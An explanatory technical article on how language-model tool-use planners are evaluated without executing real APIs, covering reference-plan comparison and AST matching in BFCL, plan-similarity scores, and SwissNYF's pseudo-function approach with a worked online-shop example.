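# Evaluating language-model tool-use planners without executing real APIs

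## Planners, function signatures and three levels of access

A tool-use planner is a large language model that turns a plain-language request into calls to software functions. For "What is the weather in Paris?" it might produce a single call to a weather function, with "Paris" as the input. A more complex request takes several calls, and the result of one is often an input to the next. Developers use such planners to query databases, send emails, run scientific software and handle customers' orders. Evaluators often cannot test a planner by running its calls, because the functions are private or expensive, or have effects that cannot be undone. Researchers have therefore developed ways to judge the calls without running them, or to run them only against stand-ins for the real functions.

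### How a language model calls a function

The model requests function calls but does not run them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, breaks the process into five steps. An application sends the model a request and a list of functions it may call. The model returns a call, which contains a function's name and its arguments (the input values). The application runs the matching code, then sends the output back to the model. The model then writes an answer or makes further calls, which repeat the process. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for the Claude models. For a few tools, such as web search, the code runs on Anthropic's servers rather than in the developer's application. With a developer's own functions, the model receives the developer's description and the result, but not the code.

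People in the field use "tool", "function" and "API function" more or less interchangeably for anything a planner may call. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a service makes available to other programs. The planner receives each tool's function signature, which contains the tool's name, its arguments and their types, its return type and a written description, but not its code.

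Real signatures are often less complete than that. OpenAI's format has fields for the name, the description and the arguments but none for the return type, and the guide advises developers to explain in words what the output represents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has an optional field for the output's structure. Leaving out this structure does little harm to a planner that reads each output before making its next call, but it matters a good deal to one that has to write the second call before the first has run, because it must predict the structure of an order record it hasn't received.

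### Choosing functions and filling in arguments

Using tools well takes two skills, and a planner can have one without the other. A developer's blog post, *LLM Agents for Tool Planning & Function Calling*, distinguishes them with an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A user wants the dot product of a vector of three zeros and a vector of three ones. The planner must first choose `torch.zeros`, `torch.ones` and `torch.dot` from the documentation and put them in a workable order, which the post calls tool planning. It must then pass the number 3 to each of the first two functions and the two resulting vectors to `torch.dot`, which the post calls function calling.

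*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), separates tool use from planning differently. It uses "tool use" for everything about a single call, including the choice of tool, and "planning" for finding the right set of tools and the right order. A complete plan covers both, since it includes the ordered calls, their arguments, and the data passed from one call to another.

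Planners also differ in when they commit themselves. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write the two possibilities as formulas. Let *q* be the request, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the calls, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on the outputs, and π the model. A step-by-step planner produces each call from everything that has happened so far:

*a*ₜ ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

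A planner that works out the whole plan in advance has only the request to go on:

(*a*₁, …, *a*_T) ~ π(*q*)

Otani and colleagues compared planning in advance with working step by step, using four language models on questions that require lookups in knowledge bases or in Wikipedia. They found no statistical evidence that working step by step was more accurate, and planning in advance used two to three times fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers charge). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge whole plans, but the advance planner in these experiments could look at the outputs so far and plan again when a call failed. Otani and colleagues suspect that advance planning seemed brittle in earlier studies because those studies left out this recovery step. The result does not apply to a planner that never receives an output, since it cannot recover in this way.

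### White-box, gray-box and black-box settings

*SwissNYF* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2024) names these levels of access. In the white-box setting, the planner can call the tools, receive their responses and read their source code. In the gray-box setting, it has descriptions of the tools and can call them and receive responses, but it cannot read their code. In the black-box setting, it has only the descriptions. Ordinary tool use, as Anthropic describes it, is gray-box.

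The names are a little unfortunate, because software testers already used them for something else. In testing, the "box" is the program under test, and a black-box tester does see what comes out of it. imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary for testers, makes external inputs and outputs the main basis of such a test. A glossary entry from the US standards agency, NIST's *black box testing*, likewise describes a method that examines what an application does without looking at its internal structure. Gray-box testing, according to NIST's *focused testing*, assumes some knowledge of the internals, whereas a gray-box planner has no such knowledge. The two vocabularies are thus about one step out of line with each other:

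| Setting in *SwissNYF* | Tool descriptions | Tool responses | Source code | Nearest term in software testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | white-box |
| Gray-box | yes | yes | no | black-box |
| Black-box | yes | no | no | none: the tester would have only the specification |

Readers from AI policy will find the same conflict in terminology. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box access" for auditors who can query an AI system and observe its outputs. Mohammadi and colleagues apply the phrase to the agent itself, when an evaluator looks only at the performance a user would notice. In tool planning, the black boxes are the tools, because the planner has no access to their internals.

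### What the planner receives and what the evaluator runs

A single label for the setting also conflates two questions with separate answers: which responses, if any, the planner receives while planning, and which functions the evaluator can run once the plan exists.

In one *SwissNYF* experiment, only the evaluator had working tools. Kumar and colleagues had their planner write complete plans without any real responses, then put real functions into the finished plans and ran them. They called this a "gray box evaluation", though the planner was in the black-box setting throughout. They had to run the plans because they scored them with ToolEval, the scoring program of the ToolBench benchmark. ToolEval needs the tools' responses and a final answer, and a black-box planner can't provide either.

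A planner can also have more access than its grading uses. In another of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues included two planners that learn from tool responses, but graded them only on whether their sequence of calls matched a recorded one. So when a planner is described as tested "in a black-box setting", a reader still needs to know which tools the planner and the grader could each run, and when.

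### Why the real functions may be out of reach

*SwissNYF* grew out of a problem that the company DevRev set for the Inter IIT Tech Meet, a student contest in India. According to the blog post, contestants received descriptions of the company's functions but no access to the functions themselves. The post's rationale is that a chief technology officer would be unlikely to give outside engineers access to a firm's private APIs, since one exploratory call to a deletion function could erase vital data.

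Secrecy is one of several reasons not to run the functions a planner calls. An evaluator may lack the keys or passwords that a service requires. Each call may cost money, or take so long that testing hundreds of plans becomes impractical. Some calls are irreversible, and Kumar and colleagues give the examples of deleting database entries and canceling jobs. Sometimes there is no function to run. In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 e-commerce tools with definitions written by a language model and no working services behind them, because they considered it often infeasible to implement every tool in so large a library. A company still designing its API is in much the same position.

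Planning before execution is also useful when the tools are available. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a planner for early-stage drug discovery that turns a request, such as 20 candidate molecules against the protein CDK2 with their predicted binding strength, into a machine-readable plan. The planner's prompt includes each tool's name, purpose, arguments and prerequisites, but omits the underlying models, service addresses and internal output fields. Before any tool runs, software checks the whole plan against the required format and the list of registered tools, and rejects invalid plans so they cannot corrupt the molecular data that the tools share. This check catches tool names that do not exist, but not well-formed plans that do the wrong thing.

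### One request and three plans

This example shows the difference between well-formed and correct. A customer of an online shop writes, "Cancel my most recent order and refund it." The planner has four tools.

```
find_orders() -> list of orders      Returns the customer's orders.
latest_order() -> order              Returns the customer's most recent order.
cancel_order(order_id) -> boolean    Cancels the order.
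refund(order_id) -> boolean          Refunds the order in full.
```

Each order has an `id` and a `date`. The application already knows which customer is writing, so no function asks for a name. Here are three plans, written as short programs in Python:

```
# Plan A
orders = find_orders()
order = max(orders, key=lambda o: o.date)
cancel_order(order.id)
refund(order.id)

# Plan B
order = latest_order()
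cancel_order(order.id)
refund(order.id)

# Plan C
orders = find_orders()
order = orders[0]
cancel_order(order.id)
refund(order.id)
```

Plan A fetches the list of orders, picks the one with the latest date, cancels it and refunds it. It is the reference plan, the sequence of calls recorded as correct for a test. Plan B achieves the same result but uses `latest_order` to find the order. Tools in large libraries often overlap like this, and Wei and colleagues point out that different sequences of calls can reach the same correct outcome.

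Plan C takes the first order in the list. The shop's real service lists the oldest order first, but the description of `find_orders` doesn't specify the sequence. Plan C therefore cancels and refunds the customer's oldest order and leaves the newest one in place. If the service accepts both calls, no call fails, and a planner that replans only after a failure, like the one Otani and colleagues tested, would not replan. For a customer with a single order, Plan C gives the right result.

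Plans A and C call the same three functions in the same order. In the blog post's terms, Plan C's tool planning is fine, but it passes the wrong order's `id` as an argument to `cancel_order` and `refund`. Plan B is correct, although it uses a different function from the reference plan.

The mistake in Plan C is easy to make because real services differ on whether a list starts with the newest or the oldest item. *List all charges*, from the documentation of the payment company Stripe, states that the most recent charges appear first, and a planner that applied this convention to the shop would write Plan C. ShipMonk's *Retrieve List of Orders* documents the opposite default for a warehousing service, with the oldest order first. The closest match to the example is the orders query at Shopify, whose software runs online shops. By default the query sorts orders by processing time, with the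 `reverse` setting at "false", but its reference page does not specify whether the oldest or newest order comes first. An answer to Bruno_Alves in *Fetching orders by transaction date ASC*, on the company's developer forum, explains that "false" gives ascending order, so the oldest comes first.

A gray-box planner could call `find_orders`, read the dates and notice the problem before cancelling anything, whereas a black-box planner has only the description. OpenAI advises developers to ask whether an intern could use a function correctly given only the information the model gets. An intern with this description of `find_orders` could not know which order the function returns first, though a careful one would sort by date, as Plan A does, or use `latest_order`. An evaluator wants to learn, among other things, whether a black-box planner takes similar care when a description leaves out a detail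 like this.

### Five ways of judging a plan

Evaluators have five main ways of telling plans like these apart:

1. **Comparison with a reference plan:** the evaluator checks the planned calls against the recorded ones, and nothing runs.
2. **Pseudo-functions:** the plan runs against stand-ins that have the real signatures, do no work and return fixed example values.
3. **Substitution:** the planner finishes its plan without real responses, and the evaluator then puts in the real functions and runs it.
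4. **Simulation:** a language model invents the responses that the real API would give.
5. **Full execution:** every call runs as the planner makes it, on the live service or on a working replica, which is ordinary code that imitates the service and keeps its own database.

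## Comparing planned calls with a reference plan

The easiest way to judge a plan is to write down the correct calls in advance and compare the planner's calls with them. The evaluator needs requests, function signatures and these reference calls, but no working functions, so the method also works for functions that are private, dangerous or not yet built. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its software checks the structure of each call instead of running it, so it can cover thousands of functions.

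Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) used such a method on a larger scale in *Switchcraft*. They were training a router, a small model that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to make the right call. To train it, they had to grade more than 1.4 million answers to find out which of eight models succeeded on which requests. Running the calls was infeasible because the requests involved thousands of functions, many of them private and owned by other companies. Except for one small group of tasks with a simulated environment, they compared each call with a recorded one.

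Comparison is also repeatable. *Notation Matters* (2026) describes BFCL as the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because BFCL's matching program is deterministic and avoids the cost and variance of a language-model judge. Agarwal and colleagues tried such a judge but gave it up because it was expensive and inconsistent, and often accepted calls with slightly wrong values. Such errors can be serious. In one of their examples, a user wants to buy 150 shares. A call with "Sell" instead of "Buy", or 1500 instead of 150, differs from the correct one in a single argument, and a comparison program catches either error without placing an order.

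When a plan doesn't match the reference, the mismatch also shows where the mistake is. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models trained on different synthetic data. On requests that need several functions, the model trained on the ToolAce data set made the wrong number of calls 36% of the time, compared with 10% and 5.5% for the other two. An average over all of BFCL's categories can hide this weakness.

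### How AST matching works

BFCL grades single calls by abstract syntax tree (AST) matching. A parser builds an AST from a line of code, with the function's name at the top and the arguments and their values branching off it. Two calls that differ only in spacing have the same tree.

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for the UK government's testing framework, includes a real test item. A player says that a die lands on six 60% of the time, and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. BFCL's authors wrote the item for a group of tests that ran the function, but its reference is a written call, so AST matching works on it too. Here are the signature, the reference and two possible answers:

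```
calc_binomial_probability(n: integer, k: integer, p: float)
    Calculates the probability of getting k successes in n trials.

Reference:  calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
Call 1:     calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, n=20, k=5)
Call 2:     calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=60.0)
```

The check has six steps:

1. The program parses the call into a function name and a set of named arguments. Llama Stack's *feat*, a code change that added BFCL's scoring to Meta's toolkit for AI applications, contains a parser for this. Both calls parse. The parser stores arguments by name, so the unusual order in Call 1 makes no difference.
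2. The function name must be the recorded one. Both calls pass.
3. Every required argument must be present. The signature requires `n`, `k` and `p`, and both calls have them.
4. The call may not contain arguments that the signature lacks. Both pass, but a call that added `sides=6` would fail.
5. Each value must have the right type. Both pass, but `p="0.6"`, which is text, would fail.
6. Each value must be one that the benchmark's authors recorded as acceptable. Call 1 passes. Call 2 fails, because 60.0 is not 0.6.

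The program caught a real mistake, a percentage given in place of a probability, without calculating the answer (about 0.13%). When a request needs several calls at once, BFCL's checker compares them with the reference as a set and requires the same number of calls, according to the summary in *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains that one wrong call makes the whole answer fail.

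Small details of the parser can make a correct call fail. Llama Stack's parser keeps only named arguments, so it drops all three values from `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)`. The call is valid Python and means the same as the reference, but it then fails at step 3.

### When the right output is no call

In BFCL's relevance detection tests, no suitable function is available, so the planner should make no call. The usual mistake is to pick a function whose name resembles the request. When asked about traffic laws in Texas, one model in the synthetic-data comparison called `lawsuit_search`. The three models made unwanted calls on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 such requests.

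Tests with no suitable function can show whether training has made a planner call functions too readily. Such a planner would look better on a benchmark where every request needs a function. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small model raised its accuracy on multi-turn conversations from 21.9% to 26.6%, while its accuracy on requests without a suitable function fell from 88.8% to 75.0%.

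The grading is crude, however. When no function is suitable, Llama Stack's version passes the planner if the parser finds no call in its output. An attempt to call `lawsuit_search` with a missing bracket therefore passes, just as a sensible refusal does. When some function is suitable, any call passes.

### What "live" means and how much each test counts

Calls in the "live" part of BFCL do not go to working services, despite the name. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's software page, describes this part as data contributed by companies and open-source developers. According to *STAR* (2026), it consists of function documentation and user requests, and was partly meant to test models on material they had not seen in training. The older "non-live" questions, which the benchmark's creators wrote, are more likely to have appeared in training data. The name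 "live" has confused even researchers who use the benchmark. *Notation Matters* leaves out the live questions on the grounds that they depend on real public APIs with changing responses, whereas Agarwal and colleagues graded them by AST matching like the rest.

The fourth version of BFCL added tasks in which the model searches the web or manages a memory store. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of another testing toolkit, gives the weights for the October 2025 release of the software. It also prints a trial run of the model qwen-plus, with only ten questions per category, which is too few to judge the model but enough to show how the formula works:

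| Group | Weight | qwen-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic (web search and memory) | 40% | 35.8% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 30% | 37.5% |
| Live single-turn calls | 10% | 85.0% |
| Non-live single-turn calls | 10% | 85.0% |
| Hallucination (no suitable function) | 10% | 95.0% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | **52.1%** |

With equal weights, the overall score would be 67.7%. The three groups that need no running tools now make up only 30% of the total. One good reason for their low weight is that single calls no longer separate models very well. All eight models that Agarwal and colleagues tested scored between 86% and 96% on BFCL's non-live single-turn questions. Because of this weighting, an overall BFCL v4 score mostly measures something other than AST matching, and the separate single-turn results are more useful for judging how well a planner writes calls.

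### Correct calls that fail the check

Agarwal and colleagues found that BFCL's checker works much better on BFCL's own questions than on those from other datasets. They wrote a more tolerant checker and graded the same GPT-5.3-chat answers with both. On BFCL's single-turn questions, measured accuracy was 84.1% with BFCL's checker and 86.7% with the tolerant one. It rose from 17.4% to 82.3% on xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 requests from Salesforce, and from 0% to 53.2% on the conversational benchmark CONFETTI.

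Some of the rejected calls differed from the reference in ways that don't matter. One listed two search keywords in the opposite order. Another left out a page number that the reference had set to its documented default, and a third gave a date as "15 June" where the reference had "15th June". Other rejections came from faults in the software. Its table of types had no entry for "object", a standard type for nested data, so it aborted on calls that contained one and marked them wrong, even when they matched the reference character for character.

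A tolerant checker can instead accept wrong calls. The new one accepts some text values that are only similar in meaning to the recorded ones. Agarwal and colleagues validated it with software tests, a manual review of random entries and a language-model judge, although they had rejected such judges as unreliable. Still, the gap on xLAM-60K is far too large to be explained by the checker's leniency. A score from AST matching depends on how well the checker fits the format of the reference answers, so a checker needs testing on each new data set before anyone trusts its scores there.

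The reference may also be wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed CONFETTI, they corrected the recorded answer in 71 of 506 entries, or 14%. In one, a user asked for their savings account balance, but the reference contained the checking account number. They also clarified 86 requests, nearly all because of dates. For example, a user might ask for a flight on December 25 without naming a year, while the reference required 2023. *CONFETTI* (2025) gives text arguments a similarity score instead of requiring an exact match, but neither method corrects for a wrong account number in the reference.

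### Scores for plans with several calls

Unlike a single call, a plan of several calls can include arguments whose values depend on earlier calls. In Plan A from the online shop, `order.id` has no value until `find_orders` has run, so an evaluator can't check it against a recorded value. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses a placeholder for such arguments and leaves them out of the strict comparison. This is reasonable for an unknown value, but in the shop example it leaves out the only argument that distinguishes Plan A from Plan C.

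What remains is the names of the functions, their order, and the links between them. Evaluators use four main scores:

- **Exact sequence match** is 1 if the plan has the same function names in the same order as the reference, and 0 otherwise. Stricter versions also compare arguments.
- **Tool F1** measures the overlap between the chosen functions and the recorded ones, whatever their order. Precision *P* is the share of the plan's functions that are in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's functions that are in the plan, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
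- **Link F1** applies the same formula to links. A link is a pair of calls in which the output of one becomes an input of the other.
- **Edit distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the plan's sequence into the reference. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a number between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

Plan B calls `latest_order`, `cancel_order` and `refund`, while the reference calls `find_orders`, `cancel_order` and `refund`. The sequences differ, so the exact match is 0. Each plan has three functions and they share two, so precision, recall and tool F1 are all 2/3. In the reference, the output of `find_orders` goes to both `cancel_order` and `refund`, which makes two links. Both links in Plan B start from `latest_order` instead, so none match and link F1 is 0. Replacing `latest_order` with `find_orders` turns Plan B's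 sequence into the reference sequence, so the edit distance is 1, or 1/3 when divided by the sequence length.

The table adds two variations on Plan A, one that forgets the refund and one that makes the refund before the cancellation.

| Plan | Does what the customer asked? | Exact match | Tool F1 | Link F1 | Edit distance (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (the reference) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
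| Plan B | yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Plan C | only if there is a single order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan A without the refund | no | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Plan A with the refund first | yes, if the shop allows it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Plan C gets a perfect score on all four measures, although it cancels the wrong order for any customer with more than one. Plan B is correct but gets no credit for its links, and it scores lower on both F1 measures than the plan that never refunds the customer.

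Comparing calls misses Plan C's mistake, which lies between the calls. Plans A and C differ only in the line that picks an order from the list, and both then make the identical call `cancel_order(order.id)`. An evaluator could compare the lines between the calls too, but that would also reject a correct plan that sorted the orders by date and took the last one.

Researchers began using these scores for tool plans in 2023 and 2024. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski et al., 2023) applied them to laboratory protocols, which are slow and expensive to test by experiment. GPT-4 first rewrote published protocols as code, with a separate set of functions for each protocol. A model then received a short description of the experiment and the list of functions, and had to reconstruct the steps. *BioPlanner* scored the choice of functions by precision and recall, and their order by edit distance.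 The functions, which the paper calls pseudofunctions, were never run and returned no example values. The researchers did carry out one model-written protocol in a real laboratory, and it worked. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the scores predict success in general.

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song et al., 2024) treats a plan as a graph, with tools as nodes and dependencies as links. It reports separate F1 scores for tools and links, which distinguishes a planner that chooses the wrong tools from one that connects the right tools incorrectly. Some links represent data passed from one tool to another, and others represent only the order of the steps. Link F1 can depend on which kind is used. If the links in the shop example represented order, Plan B would share the link from `cancel_order` to `refund` with the reference, and its link F1 would rise from 0 to 0.5.

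### Several correct plans

Plan B illustrates the main objection to reference plans: a request often has more than one correct plan, and the reference contains only one. The problem grows with plan length, because each step that can be done in two ways doubles the number of correct plans.

BFCL handles small variations by recording several acceptable values for an argument, which works well for spelling. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a request for the sales tax on purchases in three cities. The three calls can come in six orders, and each state has a full name and an abbreviation, so there are 6 × 2³ = 48 correct answers, not counting abbreviated city names. The reference lists two spellings for each state and the checker ignores the order of the calls, so nobody has to write out all 48. Different routes to the same result are harder to cover this way. Someone has to think of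 Plan B and record it as a second reference, then do the same for any new alternatives whenever the shop adds a function that overlaps with existing ones.

Comparing plans as graphs instead of sequences removes differences in order that don't matter. *OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs for plans that span 17 everyday domains, such as travel and scheduling, with nearly 100 virtual tools. A typical request is to book a flight, find a hotel and share the itinerary with colleagues. In the reference plan, sharing depends on both bookings, but neither booking depends on the other, so the planner may make them in either order. The benchmark's scores include graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes to points and links that turns one graph into another. On this measure Plan B is one change away from Plan A, since replacing `find_orders` with `latest_order` leaves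 both links in place. This is fairer than a link F1 of 0, though it still counts a correct plan as imperfect.

Order can matter even when no data passes between two calls. In one data set that Agarwal and colleagues used, the model changes to a different folder and then displays a file. Neither command uses the other's output, but reversing them would display the wrong file or none. They graded that data set with a version of their checker that takes order into account. In the shop example, too, the cancellation might have to precede the refund, but the function descriptions don't specify whether it does.

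Another approach is to write requests that have only one correct plan. Ahn and colleagues excluded ambiguous requests and those with several solutions, and at least three annotators checked each scenario. Shen and colleagues first picked a set of connected tools, then had a language model write a request to fit it. This guarantees that the reference is a plausible answer, but not that it is the only one. In the shop example, an evaluator could eliminate Plan B by deleting `latest_order` from the list of functions. The grading would then be fair, but the test would no longer show how the planner chooses between overlapping tools.

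People can also review the failures by hand. *Forethought* (2026) describes such a review for BFCL v4's multi-turn tasks, in which three annotators spent about 89 hours on answers that the software had marked wrong. Some answers had reached the right result by another valid path, and some had failed only on formatting. The annotators may not have been independent of the people whose system was being tested, so the corrected scores deserve some caution. Manual review also gives up much of the time savings that made comparison attractive.

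A language model can review the plans instead. *Planning, Creation, Usage* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, January 2024) takes this approach in UltraTool, a benchmark that covers 22 domains. Its tools have names, descriptions and arguments but no code. The planner first writes its plan in ordinary language, before it receives any list of tools, and a language-model judge scores the result. Exact matching wouldn't work for plans in free text, and a judge can give credit for a route that the reference lacks. Such a judge could well accept Plan B. To reject Plan C, it would have to detect that the description of `find_orders` doesn't specify which order comes first, and the judge that Agarwal and colleagues tried often missed subtly wrong values.

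## Running a plan against generated pseudo-functions

Comparing a plan with a reference plan examines the planner's calls without running them. If the plan is written as a program, it can also be run, even if none of the real functions exist, by replacing them with pseudo-functions of the same names. These return fixed example values, and a language model can write them from the tools' descriptions.

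When a plan runs this way, the Python interpreter stops at a misspelled function name or a missing argument and reports the line and the error, which the planner can then correct. A pseudo-function for deleting a database returns `True` without deleting anything, so destructive plans can be tested safely. Nobody has to write down a correct answer in advance, so a planner isn't penalized for taking an unexpected route. Plan B from the online shop scored badly against the reference but runs just as well as Plan A.

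### A contest with descriptions but no tools

Kumar and colleagues developed the method after DevRev's contest, which supplied only descriptions of the company's functions. IIT Madras hosted the contest in 2023, according to *Inter-IIT Tech Meet Problem Statements*, an index of past contests. The problem statement, DevRev's *AI Agent 007*, describes nine tools for managing work items such as bug reports and customers' tickets. Contestants had to build a system that answers a request with a list of tool calls in JSON. If an argument depends on an earlier call, the plan uses a reference such as `$$PREV[0]`, which means the output of the first call. If the tools can't answer the request, as with "What is the meaning of life?", the correct output is an empty list.

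This format is easy to read and grade, but it can only pass on a tool's whole output. It can't pick one order from a list or read the order's `id`, so it can't express any of the three plans for the online shop. DevRev offered bonus points for systems that could also handle calculations, loops and conditions. A program can contain all of these, which is a good reason to write the plan as code.

The problem statement is itself an example of how plans go wrong when nobody runs them. Its sample answers contain at least three mistakes:

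- They call `whoami`, but the list of tools has `who_am_i`.
- One answer passes a list of work items to `create_actionable_tasks_from_text`, which needs a text string.
- Another answers a request for a customer's high-severity tickets without filtering by severity.

A run against pseudo-functions would catch the wrong name. It would miss the type error with the list, because Python doesn't enforce declared types and a pseudo-function ignores its arguments. It would also miss the absent filter, because the same calls would be correct if the task covered a customer's tickets of every severity.

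### CodeSynth: writing the pseudo-functions

Kumar and colleagues submitted their paper on February 15, 2024, about three months after the contest's mid-term evaluation. Their software, SwissNYF, has one component that writes the pseudo-functions and another that plans with them.

CodeSynth, the component that writes the pseudo-functions, gives a language model each tool's name, description and arguments. The model writes a Python function that contains only a docstring (a description inside the code) and an example return value of the right type. For a translation tool, it wrote a function that returns `"dummy_translated_text"` whatever the input. The model then receives a second prompt to write a call to the new function with made-up arguments, which the interpreter runs. If the call fails, the model receives the error message and rewrites the function. The second prompt is for only one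 call, although Kumar and colleagues describe this as testing against a wide range of real-world scenarios.

For the online shop, CodeSynth's output might look like this, where `Order` is a small record with an `id` and a `date`:

```
def find_orders() -> list[Order]:
    """Returns the customer's orders."""
    return [Order(id="A17", date="2026-03-02")]

def cancel_order(order_id: str) -> bool:
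    """Cancels the order."""
    return True

def refund(order_id: str) -> bool:
    """Refunds the order in full."""
    return True
```

SwissNYF stores the functions in an index. When a request arrives, a search program retrieves the ones that seem relevant.

### TOPGUN: writing and repairing the plan

The planner, TOPGUN, treats the request as a programming task. Let *q* be the request, *T̂* the pseudo-functions and ρ the language model. The model writes a first program, *c*₀, and the interpreter runs it. After each failure the model also receives its previous program and the feedback *f* from that run:

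*c*₀ = ρ(*q*, *T̂*)

*c*ᵢ = ρ(*q*, *T̂*, *f*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ₋₁)

The loop ends when a program runs without an error. A parser then converts the program into an abstract syntax tree and extracts the finished plan, which is the ordered sequence of function calls with their arguments and return values.

Suppose that TOPGUN's first program for the shop is:

```
orders = find_orders()
order = orders[0]
cancel_order(id=order.id)
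refund(order.id)
```

The interpreter stops at the third line because `cancel_order` has no argument called `id`. The model uses this precise error message to correct the name to `order_id`, and the program runs to the end without putting any real order at risk. However, the repaired program is Plan C, which would still wrongly cancel the customer's oldest order.

TOPGUN's instructions can make errors harder to find. Under its prompt for ToolBench, a benchmark of more than 16,000 web APIs, the model must read fields with `.get()`, a Python method that returns a fallback value when a field is missing, and choose a realistic fallback, as in `company_info.get('contact_number', '999991999')`. This keeps the program running when the dummy data lacks a field. But if the real service names the field `phone`, the program will continue with an invented telephone number. A shop plan written this way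 could send an invented order number to `cancel_order`.

Fallbacks can also make the interpreter skip calls entirely. In one published plan, TOPGUN fetches a list of new films and loops over it, calling `title_details` for each film. If the dummy response has no `result` field, the plan falls back to an empty list, so the interpreter skips the loop body and never calls `title_details`.

### PrivateEval and its renamed functions

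Kumar and colleagues tested TOPGUN on PrivateEval, a set of 100 queries and 162 tools that they built for the black-box setting. In one query, the planner must load a multilingual data set, translate a column from French to English and run a statistical analysis. Some tools, including web search, translation and speech recognition, come from LlamaHub, a public collection. Others come from disguised versions of Pandas and NumPy, two Python libraries for data analysis.

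The Pandas functions are disguised because a language model has read a great deal of code that uses Pandas and could call the real functions from memory. The test would then be a poor measure of its ability to plan from descriptions. The method comes from *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which turned Pandas into "Monkey" and NumPy into "BeatNum", renamed the functions and data structures, and paraphrased the documentation. For instance, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe` and `isin` became `iscontain`.

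Renaming the functions reduced the share of 101 programming problems that Codex 12B solved at the first attempt from 18.88% to 1.47%. Documentation helped only slightly. When Zan and colleagues gave CodeGen, a much smaller model, descriptions of exactly the right functions, its score on the renamed Pandas problems rose from 0.95% to 2.14%. These models were weak by later standards, and a newer one may well recognise the renamed functions, since many of the new names listed in *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) are near-synonyms, such as `remove_duplicates` for `drop_duplicates` and `to_num` for `to_numeric`. Zan and colleagues also used a library released after their base model's training data had been collected. This approach is cleaner and needs no renaming, but it stops working once a newer model has trained on that library.

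PrivateEval disguises only some of its tools. The LlamaHub functions keep recognizable names such as `google_search` and `wolfram_alpha_query`, so GPT-4's training data may have covered them.

### The results on PrivateEval

All four planners in the test used GPT-4. A plan counted as a success only if its sequence of calls exactly matched the recorded one, and each score is an average over ten runs.

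| Planner | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TOPGUN | writes a whole program and repairs it against pseudo-functions | 70.58% |
| DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree) | explores a tree of possible calls and tries another branch after an error | 61.45% |
| ReAct | alternates between a written thought, a call and the call's response | 45.45% |
| Reverse Chain (modified) | starts from the last function and works back to the calls that supply its arguments | 43.75% |

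The comparison with ReAct and DFSDT is hard to interpret because both methods depend on tool responses. As *LLM Agents for Tool Planning & Function Calling* explains, ReAct uses each response to decide whether a tool was relevant, and DFSDT uses errors to decide where to search next. Kumar and colleagues place these two planners "within gray box evaluations" but do not make clear to what extent the planners received tool responses, or whether those responses were real. TOPGUN won with less information if the responses were real, but if the planners received only dummy values, they lacked the feedback they were designed to use.

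The success rates also come from comparing each plan with a reference plan, so PrivateEval doesn't measure how often a program that runs without errors is correct. Kumar and colleagues don't report results for TOPGUN without the repair rounds, so its lead may come from debugging against pseudo-functions or simply from writing the plan as code.

Exact matching requires queries with a single correct plan. Kumar and colleagues designed their queries to have only one, but at least one published example doesn't seem to meet this requirement. In it, the user asks for pictures of dogs and for "data augmentation using simple image processing techniques". TOPGUN's plan rotates, flips and crops a picture and converts it to grayscale, but a plan that only flipped and cropped the picture would also satisfy the request.

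### How certain the differences are

With 100 queries, chance considerably affects the scores. For a success rate *p* on *n* queries, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For TOPGUN this is √(0.7058 × 0.2942/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and for DFSDT it is about 4.9. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the planners is √(4.6² + 4.9²), or about 6.7 points. TOPGUN's 9-point lead over DFSDT is only 1.4 times this standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +22 points. TOPGUN's leads over ReAct and Reverse Chain, 25 and 27 points, are almost four times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

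The true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller. The planners answered the same queries, so a query-by-query comparison would remove the variation that comes from some queries being harder than others, but the paper doesn't include results for individual queries. The ten runs also average out some of the randomness in GPT-4's output, but they repeat the same 100 queries, so they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only those queries.

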